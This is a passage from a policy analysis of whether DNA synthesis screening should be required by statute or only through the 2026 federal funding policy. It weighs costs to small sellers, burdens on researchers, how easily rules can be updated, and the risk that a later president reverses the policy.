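A universal mandate would burden small companies most, and they could no longer avoid it by giving up federally funded customers. If screening cost $500,000 regardless of company size, the $20 million seller would spend about 6 percent of its $8 million margin on it, while the $2 million seller would spend more than 60 percent of its $800,000 margin. Free screening software would reduce the cost, but someone would still have to investigate the flagged orders.

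Mehta and Hopkins favour a mandate but warn that it could entrench large companies, which can absorb the cost more easily. They also think requiring outside screening too soon could shrink the market, but that the tests have now matured enough for smaller companies to cope. Their claim about the tests is more convincing for sequence screening than for customer checks, because NIST can currently test only sequence screening.

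Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for the United Kingdom and the European Union that found the benefits of screening could outweigh its costs. Those findings depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a disaster, which nobody can measure well. Zakaria and colleagues warn against making advanced practices a condition of entry, because companies in poorer countries might then give up on screening altogether. They favor starting with basic checks and tightening them over time.

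Researchers would bear some of the burden through delays and paperwork. Monrad and colleagues want far more companies to screen, but one of their goals for 2030 is that legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily. Under the Senate bill, sellers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate work, and Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The faster review would help established institutions most, because the kinds of buyers that only a statute would cover, such as new start-ups and independent scientists, would have less of a record to show.

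Another worry is that Congress writes rules that advances in biology soon make outdated. The usual example is the 2004 law on smallpox, whose loose definition covers any virus with more than 85 percent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. In 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended repealing the law, but it is still in force.

Voluntary guidance has not been much quicker to update, however. HHS chose it partly because it was easy to update, but then took 13 years to replace the 2010 version. Epstein and colleagues describe a review that began in 2018, stalled, and restarted in 2020. An agency that can change a rule at any time may still leave it unchanged for years, especially without a deadline.

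Gigi Gronvall objects to the 2026 Policy on the grounds that there are other ways to alter DNA and other defences worth funding. Her objection also applies to a statute, because even one that covered every seller would not stop someone who modifies a natural strain without ordering DNA. Zakaria and colleagues would agree that screening is one imperfect layer among several, but they see this as a reason to strengthen each layer. Mehta and Hopkins cite Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity group that decided to concentrate on DNA screening after evaluating more than 200 other physical chokepoints. Gronvall does not oppose mandates in principle. In 2010 she advised against going beyond voluntary guidance, but in 2021 she testified for the Maryland bill.

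According to Epstein and colleagues, sceptics who see screening as largely for show argue that existing oversight, such as NIH funding rules, already keeps research safe. This is a fair criticism of a funding condition, which applies to the laboratories the government already supervises most closely. It is a much weaker criticism of a statute, because many of the additional buyers a statute would cover have no such supervision.

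### What a later president could undo

A president could end the 2026 Policy without a vote in Congress. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order less than 15 months after it was issued. ARI fears that such "policy whiplash between administrations" will discourage companies from investing in screening.

Doubts about the Policy's future matter most for sellers that would gain only slightly from screening. If the $20 million seller makes 8 percent of its sales to federally funded laboratories, screening would leave it $140,000 a year better off, so it would need a little over two years to earn back the $300,000 setup cost. But it can count on only about 15 months, because the Policy takes full effect in October 2027 and a new president takes office in January 2029. It might reasonably wait. The seller with 30 percent of its sales at stake would earn back the same cost in two months, so it has no reason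 to wait.

Presidents of both parties have now tied research money to screening, and Trump's version is stricter than Biden's. A later president seems more likely to change the details than to drop the requirement, but a company that built its screening system around the current details may still have to rebuild it.

A statute would be harder to undo because a president could not repeal it, and Commerce would generally have to go through a new rulemaking to withdraw its regulations. Courts can also order an agency to act when it misses a deadline set by Congress, whereas nobody outside government could sue when OSTP missed its deadline in 2025. Even so, an attorney general could decline to bring cases, and the Senate bill provides no money for the work, so NIST could be as short of funds under a statute as it may be under the Policy.

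This durability would make the rules slower to change. If 50 nucleotides turned out to be too long a window, the White House could issue a new policy as soon as officials agreed on one. Commerce would normally have to propose a new rule, take public comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. The Senate bill reduces the delay by leaving technical details such as the length of the window to Commerce. Commerce would have to review its rules at least every two years, twice as often as the White House has promised to review the Policy, and could provisionally add newly discovered sequences of concern through a faster procedure. This division seems right because Congress would decide who has to screen and who enforces the rule, which should rarely change, and would avoid repeating the 85 percent mistake.

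Passing any such law will be difficult. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal policy actions on DNA screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, but most are reports, orders and unpassed bills, and none is a statute that requires companies to screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Even if one passes then, Commerce's rules would probably not be due until early 2028, a few months after the 2026 Policy takes full effect. Sellers, having just adapted to NIST's standards for federally funded customers, would have to adapt again if Commerce chose different ones for everybody else.
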